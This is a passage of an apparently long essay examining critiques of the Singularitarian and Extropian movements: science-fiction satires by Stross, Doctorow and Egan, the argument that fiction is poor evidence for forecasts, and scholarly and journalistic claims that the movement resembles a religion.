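The handshake probably mattered more to reporters than to members. On the mailing list in November 2001, one member complained that nobody had ever shown it to him. In *extropians "handshake"* (2001), Amara Graps replied that she had seen it a couple of times, but too many years ago to recall the details, and wondered whether one of the early press pieces had described it.

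### Where "the rapture of the nerds" came from

Science fiction writers knew the movement better than reporters did, and some were already mocking it. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes an anonymous 1994 piece in *Science Fiction Eye* about an illness whose victims talk excitedly about the Singularity and dismiss genetic engineering as obsolete. Yudkowsky once listed three works of fiction that used the word "extropian", and in two of them the Extropians were a cult. Another member of the mailing list added a novel by Allen Steele in which Extropians first appear as gangsters in the asteroid belt.

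The best-known joke compares the Singularity to the Rapture, when many American evangelicals believe Christ will take the faithful up to heaven. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* traces it to *The Cassini Division* (1998), by the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod. In the novel, Ellen Ngwethu, who defends a socialist utopia, calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds" to mock the Outwarders, people who chose to become something more than human. Shalizi (1999) used the phrase in the title of a review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, and as it spread, "for" became "of".

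MacLeod may not have invented the phrase. Pawel Frelik, in a review for the Los Angeles Review of Books, credits him with the first use, but the novelist Charles Stross, a friend of MacLeod's, told readers in 2012 that MacLeod said he had picked it up elsewhere. Stross couldn't remember where. No earlier printed example has been found.

People who quote the line rarely mention that the nerds in the novel turn out to be right. They get their Rapture, and the trouble comes from what they become. Robin Hanson, who had organised the 1998 debate on Vinge, told the Extropians' list in *MacLeod's Cassini Division* (2000) that "people like us are clearly the bad guys", and that it was interesting to see what their worst crimes looked like from MacLeod's side. He also noted that MacLeod had made his anarcho-capitalist society backward but not terrible. MacLeod objected to the Extropians' politics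 and morals, though the phrase on its own sounds like a joke about how unlikely their future is.

### What Stross, Doctorow and Egan mocked

Stross had done a lot to spread the movement's ideas. He wrote the stories that became *Accelerando* between 1998 and 2004. A founder of the Extropy Institute, commenting on the newsletter Roots of Progress, recalled Stross saying that he got the book's ideas from years of reading the Extropians' mailing list. Some readers took the book for a manifesto. In a 2011 post quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Stross on Singularity*, Stross complained of e-mails from people who assumed he was "some kind of fire-breathing extropian zealot". Yet in August 2003 he had told Locus magazine that he couldn't tell whether there would be a Singularity, and that he didn't believe everyone was going to "cyber-heaven".

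Stross and the Canadian novelist Cory Doctorow wrote two comic novellas, "Jury Service" (2002) and "Appeals Court" (2004). According to Locus' *Charles Stross* (2022), they expanded these into the 2012 novel *The Rapture of the Nerds*. In the novel, a billion people remain on Earth, and the rest have uploaded themselves to a "cloud" of computers built from dismantled moons and planets. The hero, Huw Jones, is a Welsh potter who hates technology and whose parents have left for the cloud. He serves on a jury that decides which new inventions to release on Earth, and he catches an infection that turns him into a communication device for an alien ambassador. Finally, he has to testify before a galactic court that may eliminate everyone who still has a body. Once uploaded, he can adjust his moods and intelligence with sliders.

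*Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), a discussion with readers on the online forum the WELL, records what the two writers were mocking in their book. Stross said the book was "testing to destruction" ideas that he had treated less critically in *Accelerando*. Doctorow was making fun of his own side, since he still felt the appeal of transcendence through technology. But he thought there was something hilarious about its believers' solemnity about the future and the 200 supplements a day they were supposed to take.

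The musician and writer R. U. Sirius said he had expected something more savage. Stross answered that it was hard to savage today's dreamers in a story where their dreams have already come true. Stross and Doctorow make fun of what people do with uploading but assume from the start that it works, which limits what their novel can show about the forecasts. Stross referred a reader who couldn't see how a Singularity might happen to Moravec's *Mind Children*, and called himself "a skeptic, not a hater". Doctorow was more dismissive, and thought the Singularity was useless as a literal prediction and best understood as a metaphor for anxiety about the speed of technological change.

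Reviewers found the satire scattered. Michigan Public (2012) complained that the authors had thrown in every available trope and neglected the plot, and Frelik enjoyed the jokes but thought the book offered little else.

Stross criticized how other novelists used the Singularity. In June 2008 he told *The Guardian* that many writers had misunderstood Vinge's idea and turned it into "a substitute for magic pixie dust that could do anything" (quoted in Canavan, 2008, *The Rapture of the Nerds*). If a story has a superintelligence offstage, its author can make anything happen without explaining how.

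The complaint also fits some of the movement's promises, which offer superintelligence as the answer to ageing, poverty and scarce resources alike. These promises could still be right, because a much better mind might solve all three problems. But without an account of how it would do so, people can't check them step by step.

The Australian novelist Greg Egan portrayed the movement less affectionately in *Zendegi* (2010). One character is a wealthy young man who boasts of his IQ, wants to be the first person uploaded and runs a blog called Overpowering Falsehood. Readers of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson and Yudkowsky had both written, would have recognised the target. The novel also features a Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, which plans to set off an intelligence explosion and expects something godlike to emerge within weeks or even hours. Egan was mocking the vanity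 of people who thought themselves unusually rational, and their habit of assuming that a first program would lead to a godlike intelligence while ignoring the engineering required.

In the main plot of Egan's *Zendegi*, a dying father has a much smaller ambition. He wants to leave behind a partial simulation of himself to help raise his son, and even that doesn't work well enough to use. One reader in the WELL discussion saw the novel as part of a trend he called the "Torpid Singularity", in which reaching the Singularity takes longer and is messier than the enthusiasts of the 1990s had thought.

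Stross has since moved further from the idea, and in *dude you broke the future* (2018) he rejected the Singularity as a way of explaining what is happening to the world. By 2023 he was accusing technology billionaires of the mistake that reporters had once attributed to fans. He said they had read the cyberpunk novels of the 1980s and "mistook a dystopia for a road map" (quoted in Willison, 2023). But people don't simply copy what they read. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) starts from the puzzle that Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and other billionaires with libertarian views name Iain M. Banks, a left-wing author, as their favourite.

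### Why a story is poor evidence

In a book published in English in 2003, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas supplied an academic phrase for the charge, "a new variety of science-fiction science". He described bodies full of performance-boosting prostheses and "the intelligence of angels available on hard drives" as fantastic images. *Transhumanism and its Genesis* (Coenen, 2014) quotes the passage at length. Habermas left open whether the speculations were feverish imagination or serious prediction, displaced religious hope or science fiction, so the passage is less dismissive than the phrase suggests. He used the speculations only as examples of people beginning to treat human nature as a tool. He thought this would change how people understood themselves as responsible for their own lives, which could happen even if none of the predictions came true.

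Christopher Coenen himself thinks it is too narrow to see transhumanism as science fiction disguised as science. He traces its central ideas to *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872), a history of the world by the explorer Winwood Reade, which ends by predicting that people in new bodies will colonise space and invent immortality. H. G. Wells took up the theme in a 1902 lecture to the Royal Institution, and the scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal added technical detail. So the ideas didn't all come from novels. But Reade could no more know the future than a novelist could, and he thought scientists would eventually predict history as reliably as the movements of the planets.

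The argument behind the ridicule is that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is coming, as the psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out in 2008. This applies wherever the ideas came from. A story is evidence for a future only if writers are more likely to produce it when that future is coming than when it isn't. Writers can't see the future, so they would write plenty of vivid novels about uploading either way. A well-informed novelist may have good reasons for expecting something, but then those reasons are the evidence, and a reader can check them without the plot.

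Novelists also choose what to tell for reasons unrelated to probability. A plot needs someone to care about, a conflict and an ending, preferably one that settles everything. A novel about forty years of uneven progress in machines and committee debates over standards would be hard to sell. Stross made much the same point in his 2023 talk, saying that science fiction writers are entertainers whose audience has learned what to expect from earlier science fiction. *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction* quotes him as saying that "any foresight is strictly coincidental".

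Detail makes the problem worse, because each added detail makes a story less likely but easier to imagine, and people tend to find what they can easily imagine more believable. If a story depends on ten independent developments, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

Doctorow interviewed Ray Kurzweil for *Asimov's Science Fiction* magazine in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*. He notes there that science fiction writers usually skip the hardest step, which is explaining how a machine becomes conscious. Heinlein's computer Mike, for example, just becomes conscious once it is complex enough. Doctorow thought Kurzweil had done something similar in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. As he understood the proposal, scientists would scan a brain and then let a computer evolve a working model of it by generating huge numbers of candidates, keeping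 the best, varying those and repeating.

That procedure needs a test for which candidates are best, and nobody has one that can pick out, from a trillion models of a brain, the one most like a conscious mind, let alone the one most like the person scanned. Without such a test, the procedure can mutate models but can't select among them. Kurzweil conceded the point and called the passage "a sleight of hand". He said his next book would fill the gap, because researchers would work out how each of the brain's several hundred regions functions and model them one by one. This was an improvement, since researchers can succeed or fail at modeling a particular region. Doctorow's objection was a good one because he had found a missing step, and it didn't depend on anything Heinlein wrote.

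### The movement's answers

When McClellan visited him, More answered the charge by saying that everything he printed in *Extropy* had to seem to him "within the bounds of scientific possibility", and that the group's ideas "don't require any new physics to work". He thought that people failed to distinguish different kinds of far-out idea, and that the Extropians just followed a chain of thought much further than most people were willing to.

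This is a good answer to anyone who puts uploading in the same class as faster-than-light travel, because no known law of physics rules out a mind that runs on a computer. But many possible things will never happen, and small doubts multiply over a long chain of reasoning, as in the calculation above. More's magazine, *Extropy*, didn't always meet his standard. McClellan mentions articles on time travel and on wormholes that people could travel through, which would need far more of a form of negative energy than anyone knows how to produce. The magazine had also printed the article by "A" against the laws of nature.

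Vinge answered that the Singularity made science fiction harder to write, so storytellers had little reason to invent it. In his 1983 column he wrote that it "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers", and ten years later he described them running into "an opaque wall across the future". He had run into the problem himself. In a note to "Bookworm, Run!", his 1966 story about a chimpanzee linked to a computer, he explained that he had never written the important sequel, about the first human being with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John W. Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

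Novelists found ways round the wall. SF Encyclopedia lists several:

- Some writers show the change from outside, through animals or through people it has passed over.
- Others stop just before it happens, or set the story long afterwards.
- Vinge himself, in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), has his characters sleep through it in suspended animation.

The idea ruled out one kind of story but made another possible, and in 2001 Vinge told *Locus* that almost all his fiction since the early 1980s had dealt with it. His complaint is still good evidence that he didn't adopt the Singularity to make plotting easier. He also recalled first using the term on a scientific panel in 1982, four years before the novel. None of this shows whether a Singularity will happen, since an idea that makes fiction harder to write can still be false.

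Yudkowsky agreed with the critics that fiction should not be treated as evidence, an error he called "generalisation from fictional evidence" in a 2007 essay. He was tired of people who responded to any mention of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if the films were historical cases to learn from. He argued that even the most diligent science fiction writer isn't producing an analysis, because a storyteller has to choose one course of events, whereas a forecaster should spread probability over many. He illustrated the difference with a few lines of an adventure story that were unreadable because he had left in the alternatives and their percentages.

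### Did the movement keep to this standard?

The Singularitarians owed a lot to the novelist Vernor Vinge. *The Technological Singularity* (Stephens 2015) quotes the central speech of his *Marooned in Realtime*, in which the characters wake fifty million years in the future, find no other humans, and argue about what happened. One of them says that people had extrapolated nineteenth-century trends and got results that seemed absurd, such as men on the Moon, but later came true. The character adds that by 2200 people could increase intelligence itself, which is the basis of all progress, and that what followed was a Singularity and not an extinction. Vinge made a similar case to the NASA symposium seven years after the novel, and his *Bibliography of the Singularity* (2010) lists stories by Poul Anderson and Isaac Asimov alongside other sources.

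But Vinge's argument can be examined apart from the novel, and the movement did examine it. Yudkowsky traced his own conversion to the author's note commenting on the story "Bookworm, Run!" During the 1998 debate, Finney (1998), a programmer and regular contributor to the Extropians' list, discussed the popular analogy that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect. If the analogy held, nobody could usefully analyse what posthumans would do. Finney called it attractive but asked whether it was right. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis*, from the same month, is nonfiction, and readers can assess its argument about bottlenecks without having read any science fiction.

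The movement did less well when it described what would happen after the Singularity. In *I am the very model of a Singularitarian* (2011), the novelist Karl Schroeder explained that professional foresight usually uses a set of scenarios, often four, to prepare people for surprises. Its opposite is the "default future", which everybody assumes is coming. In 1998 Yudkowsky considered several outcomes for humanity, but nearly all began with one machine quickly improving itself beyond human reach and then deciding what to do with everyone.

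That opening has a close parallel in Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), where minds suddenly leap to a higher level of existence. The novel also gave the movement its word "Power", which made it much more natural to ask what a single being would want than how many such systems there would be, who would own them, or how people would live alongside them during the years when they were only somewhat better than humans. Yudkowsky had separate arguments for a sudden jump, so the novel doesn't refute him, but it may help explain why the group gave so little attention to slower futures with many such systems.

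The movement's most serious early mistake was Yudkowsky's certainty in 1998 that the Powers would be ethical. That belief can't have come from *A Fire Upon the Deep*, though, because the novel's villain is a Power that enslaves and destroys whole civilisations.

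## The charge that it is a religion

Outsiders have compared the movement to a religion more often than to anything else. Doctorow began his interview with Kurzweil by admitting that he couldn't tell whether the Singularity was "a technical belief system or a spiritual one". Journalists mostly make the comparison as a joke. Academics have used it to make several claims, any of which could be true without the others: that the forecasts follow the plot of ancient apocalypses, that the movement does for its members what a church does, that it promises an afterlife, and that its members believe without evidence.

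### Apocalyptic AI

Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, worked out the first claim in the most detail. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College in New York, uses the name "Apocalyptic AI" for popular books on AI and robotics that share the structure of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. His main examples are two books each by Moravec and Kurzweil. The authors of ancient apocalypses such as the Book of Revelation believed that good people were suffering because evil forces had power over the world. They expected God to defeat those forces soon and to give the faithful eternal life in a new kingdom. Geraci finds the same story in the robotics books:

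1. **A divided world.** The ancient writers divided the world between good and evil. Moravec and Kurzweil divide it between the mind, which they value, and the body, which holds the mind back. In *Mind Children*, Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death.
2. **Alienation.** The ancient believer felt out of place in a wicked world. In the robotics books, people are out of place in their own bodies, because they learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades in which to think.
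3. **A turning point that is near and inevitable.** For the ancient writers, God had already settled that the change would come. Kurzweil relies on a "law of accelerating returns", which he thinks drives both evolution and technology.
4. **A purified new world.** Revelation ends with the New Jerusalem. Moravec pictured robots spreading through space and leaving behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". Kurzweil expected the "dumb" matter of the universe to turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence".
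5. **New bodies.** Paul promised Christians bodies that would never decay. Kurzweil wrote that people "don't always need real bodies", since a virtual one will do in a virtual environment. Uploaded minds could live for ever by copying themselves, and Moravec thought they might even bring back the dead as simulations.

Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add a parallel in the order of events. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys the old world. The robotics writers likewise expect technology to produce a paradise on earth before it overthrows biological life. Moravec called the first stage a "comfortable tribalism", in which machines do the work.

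The later steps match better than the earlier ones. A body that forgets things is inconvenient but not evil, and Kurzweil's books have no figure like Satan. Many ancient apocalypses comforted people who felt oppressed, a description that hardly fits successful engineers and inventors. Geraci also acknowledges exceptions among his own examples, such as the engineer Kevin Warwick, who expected people to keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

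The activists around Yudkowsky fit the pattern less well. In an apocalypse God guarantees the ending, but by 1998 Yudkowsky no longer took human survival for granted. The *Singularitarian Principles* also defined members by what they did to bring about the Singularity, which would make little sense if it were certain to come. Geraci's account therefore describes Kurzweil's followers much better than it describes the people who had redefined "Singularitarian" for themselves.

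Geraci also claims that these hopes result from the apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture. The resemblance can't establish this, because anyone who hates death might imagine a world without it. His comparison with Japan is better evidence. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories there installed their first robots, and the roboticist Minoru Asada thought Japanese people see a machine as "a friend or partner". Popular books on robotics in Japan drew on Buddhism and Shinto, and did not promise an escape from the body. But two cultures are a small sample, and Geraci warns against reading too much into the best-known Japanese example, the roboticist Masahiro Mori's statement that robots have the Buddha-nature. Mori was applying a belief that everything has it.

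Geraci thinks the forecasts deserve attention "whether or not they are plausible", and he credits the forecasters with intellectual honesty about their spiritual aims. Popular science books affect what governments and companies fund, so he wants the public to be able to recognise and debate the religious reasons for funding robotics. This request would be sensible even if all of Kurzweil's predictions came true.

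### A secular faith

In *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012), Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, a scholar of Judaism at Arizona State University, asked what transhumanism does for the people who hold it. She concluded that it "functions as a religion, albeit a secularized one". She applied this mainly to people who look forward to immortality inside computers, and regarded those who just want to improve human bodies and minds in the present as simply secular.

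Part of her case concerns the biologist Julian Huxley, whom she credits with coining "transhumanism" in 1957. Thirty years earlier, he had published *Religion without Revelation*. He wanted a new system of belief in which humanity would take charge of its own evolution, and he readily described it with words such as "destiny" and "the sacred".

The rest of Tirosh-Samuelson's case depends on what transhumanists and religious believers share. Both pursue perfection, want to end poverty, sickness and suffering, and hope to transcend the human condition. They differ mainly in method, with believers using prayer, ritual and moral discipline and transhumanists using technology.

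Many of these features also fit things that nobody calls a religion. Public health officials want to end sickness, and most nineteenth-century liberals believed that the future would be better than the past. Tirosh-Samuelson's own list of features that religions tend to share includes supernatural beings, ritual and prayer, which most transhumanists do without. She predicted that transhumanism would eventually develop its own rituals, which implies that it didn't yet have many.

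She also classed the more futuristic transhumanists as a new religious movement, the scholarly term for many of the groups that the press calls cults. She uses the scholar Amarnath Amarasingam's definition, which says such movements are loosely organised, claim some special knowledge and nearly always centre on a charismatic leader. They risk falling apart when the leader dies or loses credibility. Amarasingam thought futurology qualified because it had charismatic leaders, authoritative texts and a fairly complete vision of salvation.

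The point about leaders is the easiest to check. Yudkowsky disowned the movement's founding texts, and the institute changed course and carried on. A group that treated those texts as scripture would have found that hard. This is weaker evidence that the movement didn't depend on a leader, since Yudkowsky was still there to explain what had replaced the texts.

Tirosh-Samuelson found several religious parallels to Kurzweil's ideas. The closest is the thought of Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who wanted all humanity to unite in raising the dead by scientific means. Kurzweil told *Rolling Stone* that technology might one day resurrect his father. She also cites the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who compared Kurzweil to Hegel. In Hegel's account, history is the process by which spirit becomes fully conscious of itself, and for Kurzweil the universe eventually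 wakes up. These similarities are not evidence of influence, and Tirosh-Samuelson allows that Kurzweil may not have known the details of Fedorov's theology.

A few transhumanists welcomed the label. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge proposed a religion for a "galactic civilization" and expected immortality through technology to largely displace existing religions. Gregory Jordan urged fellow transhumanists to define their outlook as a religion because it gave them direction and purpose. He thought theirs would be free of dogma and of "fideistic certitude", meaning certainty that rests on faith.

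Others already had a religion and saw no need for a new one. Mormons believe that people can progress towards godhood, and the Mormon Transhumanist Association was the first religious group to affiliate with the World Transhumanist Association. The Mormon association's president at the time, Cannon (2011), replied to Matthew Bailey's magazine article on the question in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*. He agreed with Bailey that the Singularity is not in itself a religion but is compatible with religious views.

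### The Singularity and the Rapture

The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner took the old joke about the "rapture of the nerds" seriously and compared transhumanist forecasts with the work of popular evangelical writers. Tirosh-Samuelson explains, in introducing his essay, that transhumanists and these evangelicals both expect a radical transformation of nature and believe it has already begun, but disagree about how much control people have over it.

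That disagreement is large. The evangelical writer Hal Lindsey set out a detailed timetable in *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970). In his account, Christ takes believers up to heaven almost without warning and returns seven years later to rule the earth for a thousand years. Then he takes apart the atoms of the old world and makes a new world. Human technology mostly adds to the destruction, and only God can rescue anyone. Kurzweil also describes history in stages and expects the matter of the universe to change, but in his version people cause the change with their own inventions, and it is not reserved for those who believed in it beforehand.

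*The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, a First Things blog post from the eve of a predicted Second Coming, lists simpler similarities. It says that both events are supposed to happen at a specific moment, and that people who expect either one have faith in something they can't see. The first similarity is trivial, since an eclipse also happens at a specific moment. The second is a serious charge if the people who expect a Singularity have no evidence for it.

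### An afterlife in software

The movement's hopes come closest to religious ones in its promise of life after death. Kurzweil expects a person's "mind file" to live on after the body dies. He and Moravec think a person's identity lies in a pattern in the brain, not in a particular body, so a good enough replica would be as good as the original.

This view faces a well-known philosophical problem. Suppose a technician scans Anna's brain and makes two replicas from the scan. If having Anna's pattern is enough to be Anna, then both replicas are Anna, and so they are the same person as each other. But they can sit in different rooms and learn different things, and someone can delete one without harming the other. Having the right pattern is therefore not enough. Making only one replica doesn't solve the problem, because whether the first replica is Anna shouldn't depend on whether the technician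 later makes a second.

Supporters of uploading have two good answers, neither of which requires a soul. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters, and that a replica who carries on Anna's memories and plans gives her nearly everything she could want from survival. Others suggest replacing the brain a little at a time, so that there is never a moment when one person stops and another starts. But many people who hope to upload themselves expect to wake up inside the computer, and Parfit's argument gives them no reason to expect that. A Christian can say that the soul determines which replica, if either, is Anna. Kurzweil and Moravec have dropped the soul but still need something else to determine this.

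Bringing back the long dead would be harder, because most of the information about them is probably lost. It would also require a superintelligence that cared enough to try. Anyone who counts on that is trusting in the kindness of a higher being, which is close to what religious people mean by faith. Yudkowsky once trusted the Powers in this way.

Singularitarianism and religion may also share a psychological cause. Sheldon Solomon, Jeff Greenberg and Tom Pyszczynski, the psychologists who developed terror management theory, argue that people cope with their mortality by holding on to beliefs that promise some kind of survival. If they are right, uploading may appeal to some atheists for the same reason that heaven appeals to Christians.

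### Belief without evidence

Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, tried to prove that belief in the Singularity is a kind of faith. Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, define fideism as the view that people ought to believe certain things without evidence, or even against it. Their argument has six steps:

1. The claim that the Singularity will happen within about a century is "weighty", because the event would be profound, and "unseen", because nobody has observed it.
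2. There are only three possible grounds for believing a claim of this kind. Rationalists ask for a deductive proof or argument, empiricists ask for direct perception, and fideists do without either.
3. The abstract arguments for the Singularity all fail.
4. What people can perceive counts against it, since a bright toddler is far better at conversation than any machine.
5. Those who believe in the Singularity are therefore fideists.
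6. Fideism may be acceptable in religion, where the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard defended it, but it is not acceptable in science and engineering.

The second step is the weakest. The claim that a major earthquake will hit California within a century is weighty and unseen, and nobody can deduce it from first principles or perceive it in advance. Seismologists believe it because they know how often such earthquakes have happened and can measure the strain along the faults. They are not fideists, so there must be good grounds for belief that strict rationalism and empiricism leave out.

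The Bringsjords could reply that their framework has more moderate versions, one of which requires only an "evident" argument instead of a proof. But if arguments from probability are allowed, Good's intelligence explosion and Yudkowsky's analysis of bottlenecks must also be judged as arguments from probability. The outcome then depends on the third step, which the two sides were already debating.

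The full version of the paper does discuss Chalmers's argument, but objects that his first premise, that human-level AI will arrive unless something prevents it, isn't certain, because human minds might be more powerful than any ordinary computer. This is true but doesn't answer Chalmers, whose argument doesn't need certainty. Vinge replied that pure rationalism was not much use outside mathematics. He recommended considering several scenarios and watching for signs of which one was coming true. He conceded that some enthusiasts probably were fideists, and said that was fine, because without such people the world would have fewer failures but would also lose or delay many innovations.

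The fourth step is out of date. Language models now hold conversations that no toddler could follow, so the Bringsjords' main perceptual evidence against the Singularity is gone, though this doesn't show that a Singularity is coming.

The charge is still fair against some individuals. Yudkowsky's confidence in 1998 that he could build a superhuman AI was neither an argument nor an observation. In a comment under Bringsjord and Bringsjord's abstract, Bailey sensibly thought that not all belief in the Singularity was fideistic but that a great deal of it was, especially among those who "preach" it. Two people can make the same forecast, one because of an argument and the other out of hope, so the charge has to be judged separately for each person.

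### How members replied

Members had an official answer to the charge in the Ultratechnology principle, which held that a superintelligence would be a product of engineering and subject to the laws of physics. Jordan tried to get around this by calling future beings "supernatural" if they had the fullest powers possible in nature. But powers that are possible in nature are natural, so this only redefines the word.

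They could also point out that the Singularity offers no reward for belief. Many Christians think that faith affects salvation. Under the principle of Globalism, a sceptic who had never heard of Vinge would share Yudkowsky's fate, whether that was Apotheosis or death. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres, a prominent critic, describes cryonics as a possible form of resurrection for people who don't live long enough. Cryonics does give an advantage to those who sign up for it, but only if the procedure works, and their chances don't depend on whether they believe in it.

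In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko described a future superintelligence that would punish people who had known it might exist and hadn't done everything they could to help create it. The story became known as Roko's Basilisk. In The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, calls this "AI hell", with a need to convert every nonbeliever. Yudkowsky banned discussion of the story on LessWrong and said it had caused "actual psychological damage".

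The comparison with hell is a good one, since in the story a higher being threatens to torture people endlessly for failing it. The part about conversion is less convincing. In the usual version the threat applies only to people who have heard of it, so anyone who believed the story and cared about others would keep quiet. Yudkowsky's ban was meant to stop the story from spreading, which is the opposite of missionary work. Members also didn't have to accept the story to belong.

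Some members worried more about their own behaviour than about their doctrine. Yudkowsky's protest against the name "Eliezerarians" was partly a joke, but he returned to the subject of cults in a 2007 essay, "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult". He argued that ordinary human loyalty is enough to make a group cultish, even if its cause is good, and that members have to keep working against this tendency. Churches also warn their members against idolatry, so his warning doesn't prove that the group was healthy. But it suggests that seeing how a group treats people who disagree with its leader is a more practical test than comparing doctrines.

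Kurzweil's language is harder for the movement to explain away. Geraci notes that Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest" and wrote about the need for a new religion. In a conversation in *The Singularity Is Near*, Bill Gates asks whether this religion has a God, and Kurzweil answers that it doesn't yet but will.

In the same book Kurzweil denied that he had come to his views by looking for a substitute for traditional faith. He said he had started studying technology trends to time his inventions. Both accounts could be true, because someone can arrive at a forecast by plotting the price of computing and then find spiritual meaning in the result. The forecast would still depend on the data, but the meaning would be religious in an ordinary sense, and Kurzweil's followers would have little reason to object when outsiders pointed this out.

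### Which definition of religion?

Some groups are religions on almost any definition. Geraci and Robinson describe one, the Panacea Society, which owned the site in Bedford, England, of their 2018 conference on AI and the apocalypse. The society began in 1919, when Mabel Barltrop and three followers declared her the daughter of God. Its members believed that the Garden of Eden had been in Bedford, and they sent thousands of people linen squares carrying Barltrop's breath, which were supposed to turn tap water into a cure for all illnesses. The last member, who had spent most of her life waiting for the return of Christ, died in 2012.

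The Singularitarians are a borderline case, and Tirosh-Samuelson accepts that whether transhumanism has religious aspects depends on how one defines "religion". The philosopher and psychologist William James offered a definition that is about individuals and not institutions. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), he defined religion as the feelings, acts and experiences of individuals in their solitude, in relation to whatever they consider divine. He thought mystical states were its core and gave them four marks:

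- The person can't put the experience into words.
- It seems to reveal some deep truth.
- It doesn't last long.
- It comes over the person, who feels passive.

James judged such experiences by their effects on a person's life rather than their causes, so a state that came from a drug or a machine could still count.

This definition applies to individuals rather than to the movement as a whole. Some Mormon transhumanists would qualify as religious, because they experience technology as part of God's continuing creation. Yudkowsky's conversion on reading Vinge fails the first of James's tests, because he came away with an argument that he could explain to anyone.

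The verdict changes with the definition:

| Religion means | Who uses this meaning | Kurzweil's followers | Yudkowsky's activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in supernatural beings | Members, in their own defence | No | No |
| The plot of a Jewish or Christian apocalypse | Geraci | Mostly | In part, because the ending might be bad |
| A source of meaning and a way of life | Tirosh-Samuelson | Yes, for the committed | Yes |
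| Belief without evidence | Bringsjord and Bringsjord | Some of them | Some of them |
| Personal experience of the divine | James | A few | Hardly any |

Each side prefers a definition that suits it. If religion requires supernatural beings, the movement is clearly not one, but some forms of Buddhism might not be either. The movement does count as a religion if the term covers anything that gives people meaning and a way of life, but so do Marxism and some kinds of environmentalism. Geraci's definition is narrower and more informative because it specifies which religions the ideas resemble and how.

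### The comparison in 2026

By 2026, critics were directing the comparison at the leaders and staff of the big AI companies. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) attributed the same dream to Moravec, Kurzweil and their present-day successors, that technology will fix a broken world and an imperfect body. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) repeats a remark from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which an OpenAI researcher told Hao about developers who thought that building human-level AI would cause "a rapture. Literally, a rapture." This is one person's description of colleagues, so it is poor evidence of how common the belief is.

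Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* and a Christian, discussed the subject on a podcast in September 2026, as Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*. Kelly saw "something to 'the rapture of the nerds'", because people expected AI either to make everyone immortal or to kill everyone. He called himself a "protopian", someone who expects things to improve slowly and unevenly, with new problems at every step. He said paradise would bore him because there would be nothing left to do.

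Kelly is right that many people talk only about the two extremes, but the forecasts Gilman quotes allow for many outcomes in between. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Gilman may be right to doubt that Hubinger's number has any real basis, but even a badly founded probability differs from a prophecy, because the person giving it accepts that the event may not happen.

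Kelly also argued that a singularity is visible only in retrospect. Early humans did not foresee that language would reorganise their society, he suggested, and every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before takeoff. He is right about the mathematics, since a quantity that doubles every year grows at the same rate throughout. This is a good objection to anyone who reads a date for the Singularity off such a curve. It doesn't work against Vinge's definition, because people might well notice the creation of a mind more intelligent than any human when it happened.

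Gilman borrowed a phrase from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who thought that communists and fascists were trying to "immanentize the eschaton", or bring about the end of history in this world by human effort. In Gilman's view, AI companies do the same whether they promise abundance or fear extinction, because in both cases a small group of initiates believes it is overseeing the last judgment. The parallel fits those who promise abundance better, because Voegelin's revolutionaries wanted the end of history to come, whereas many of those who expect extinction are trying to prevent it. It fits best when people fear the result and keep building, which was the complaint of the Anthropic researcher whose resignation prompted Gilman's article.

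Critics who call the movement a religion object to it for different reasons. In Religion News Service's report, Epstein calls it a more influential religion than most others in the world today. *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith* (Sammons, 2026), published in the Catholic magazine *Crisis*, uses an acronym that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined for seven related ideologies. Sammons calls the movement "an ape of Catholicism", so he objects to it as a false religion and does not object to religion itself.

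In *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, Kahn (2026) calls a forecast religious as a way of saying that nothing supports it. Elon Musk had predicted that "Money won't matter in 2036". Kahn first took this as an economic claim, but he decided that there was no particular reason to believe it and reinterpreted it as a vision of paradise, like the lion lying down with the lamb. His conclusion depends on that judgment about the evidence, as the Bringsjords' argument did. Musk's prediction is also easier to test than most visions of paradise because it has a date.

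## The charge that it is naive utopianism

Many critics thought the Singularitarians were utopians, people who describe a perfect society, religious or secular, but neglect the question of how to reach it.

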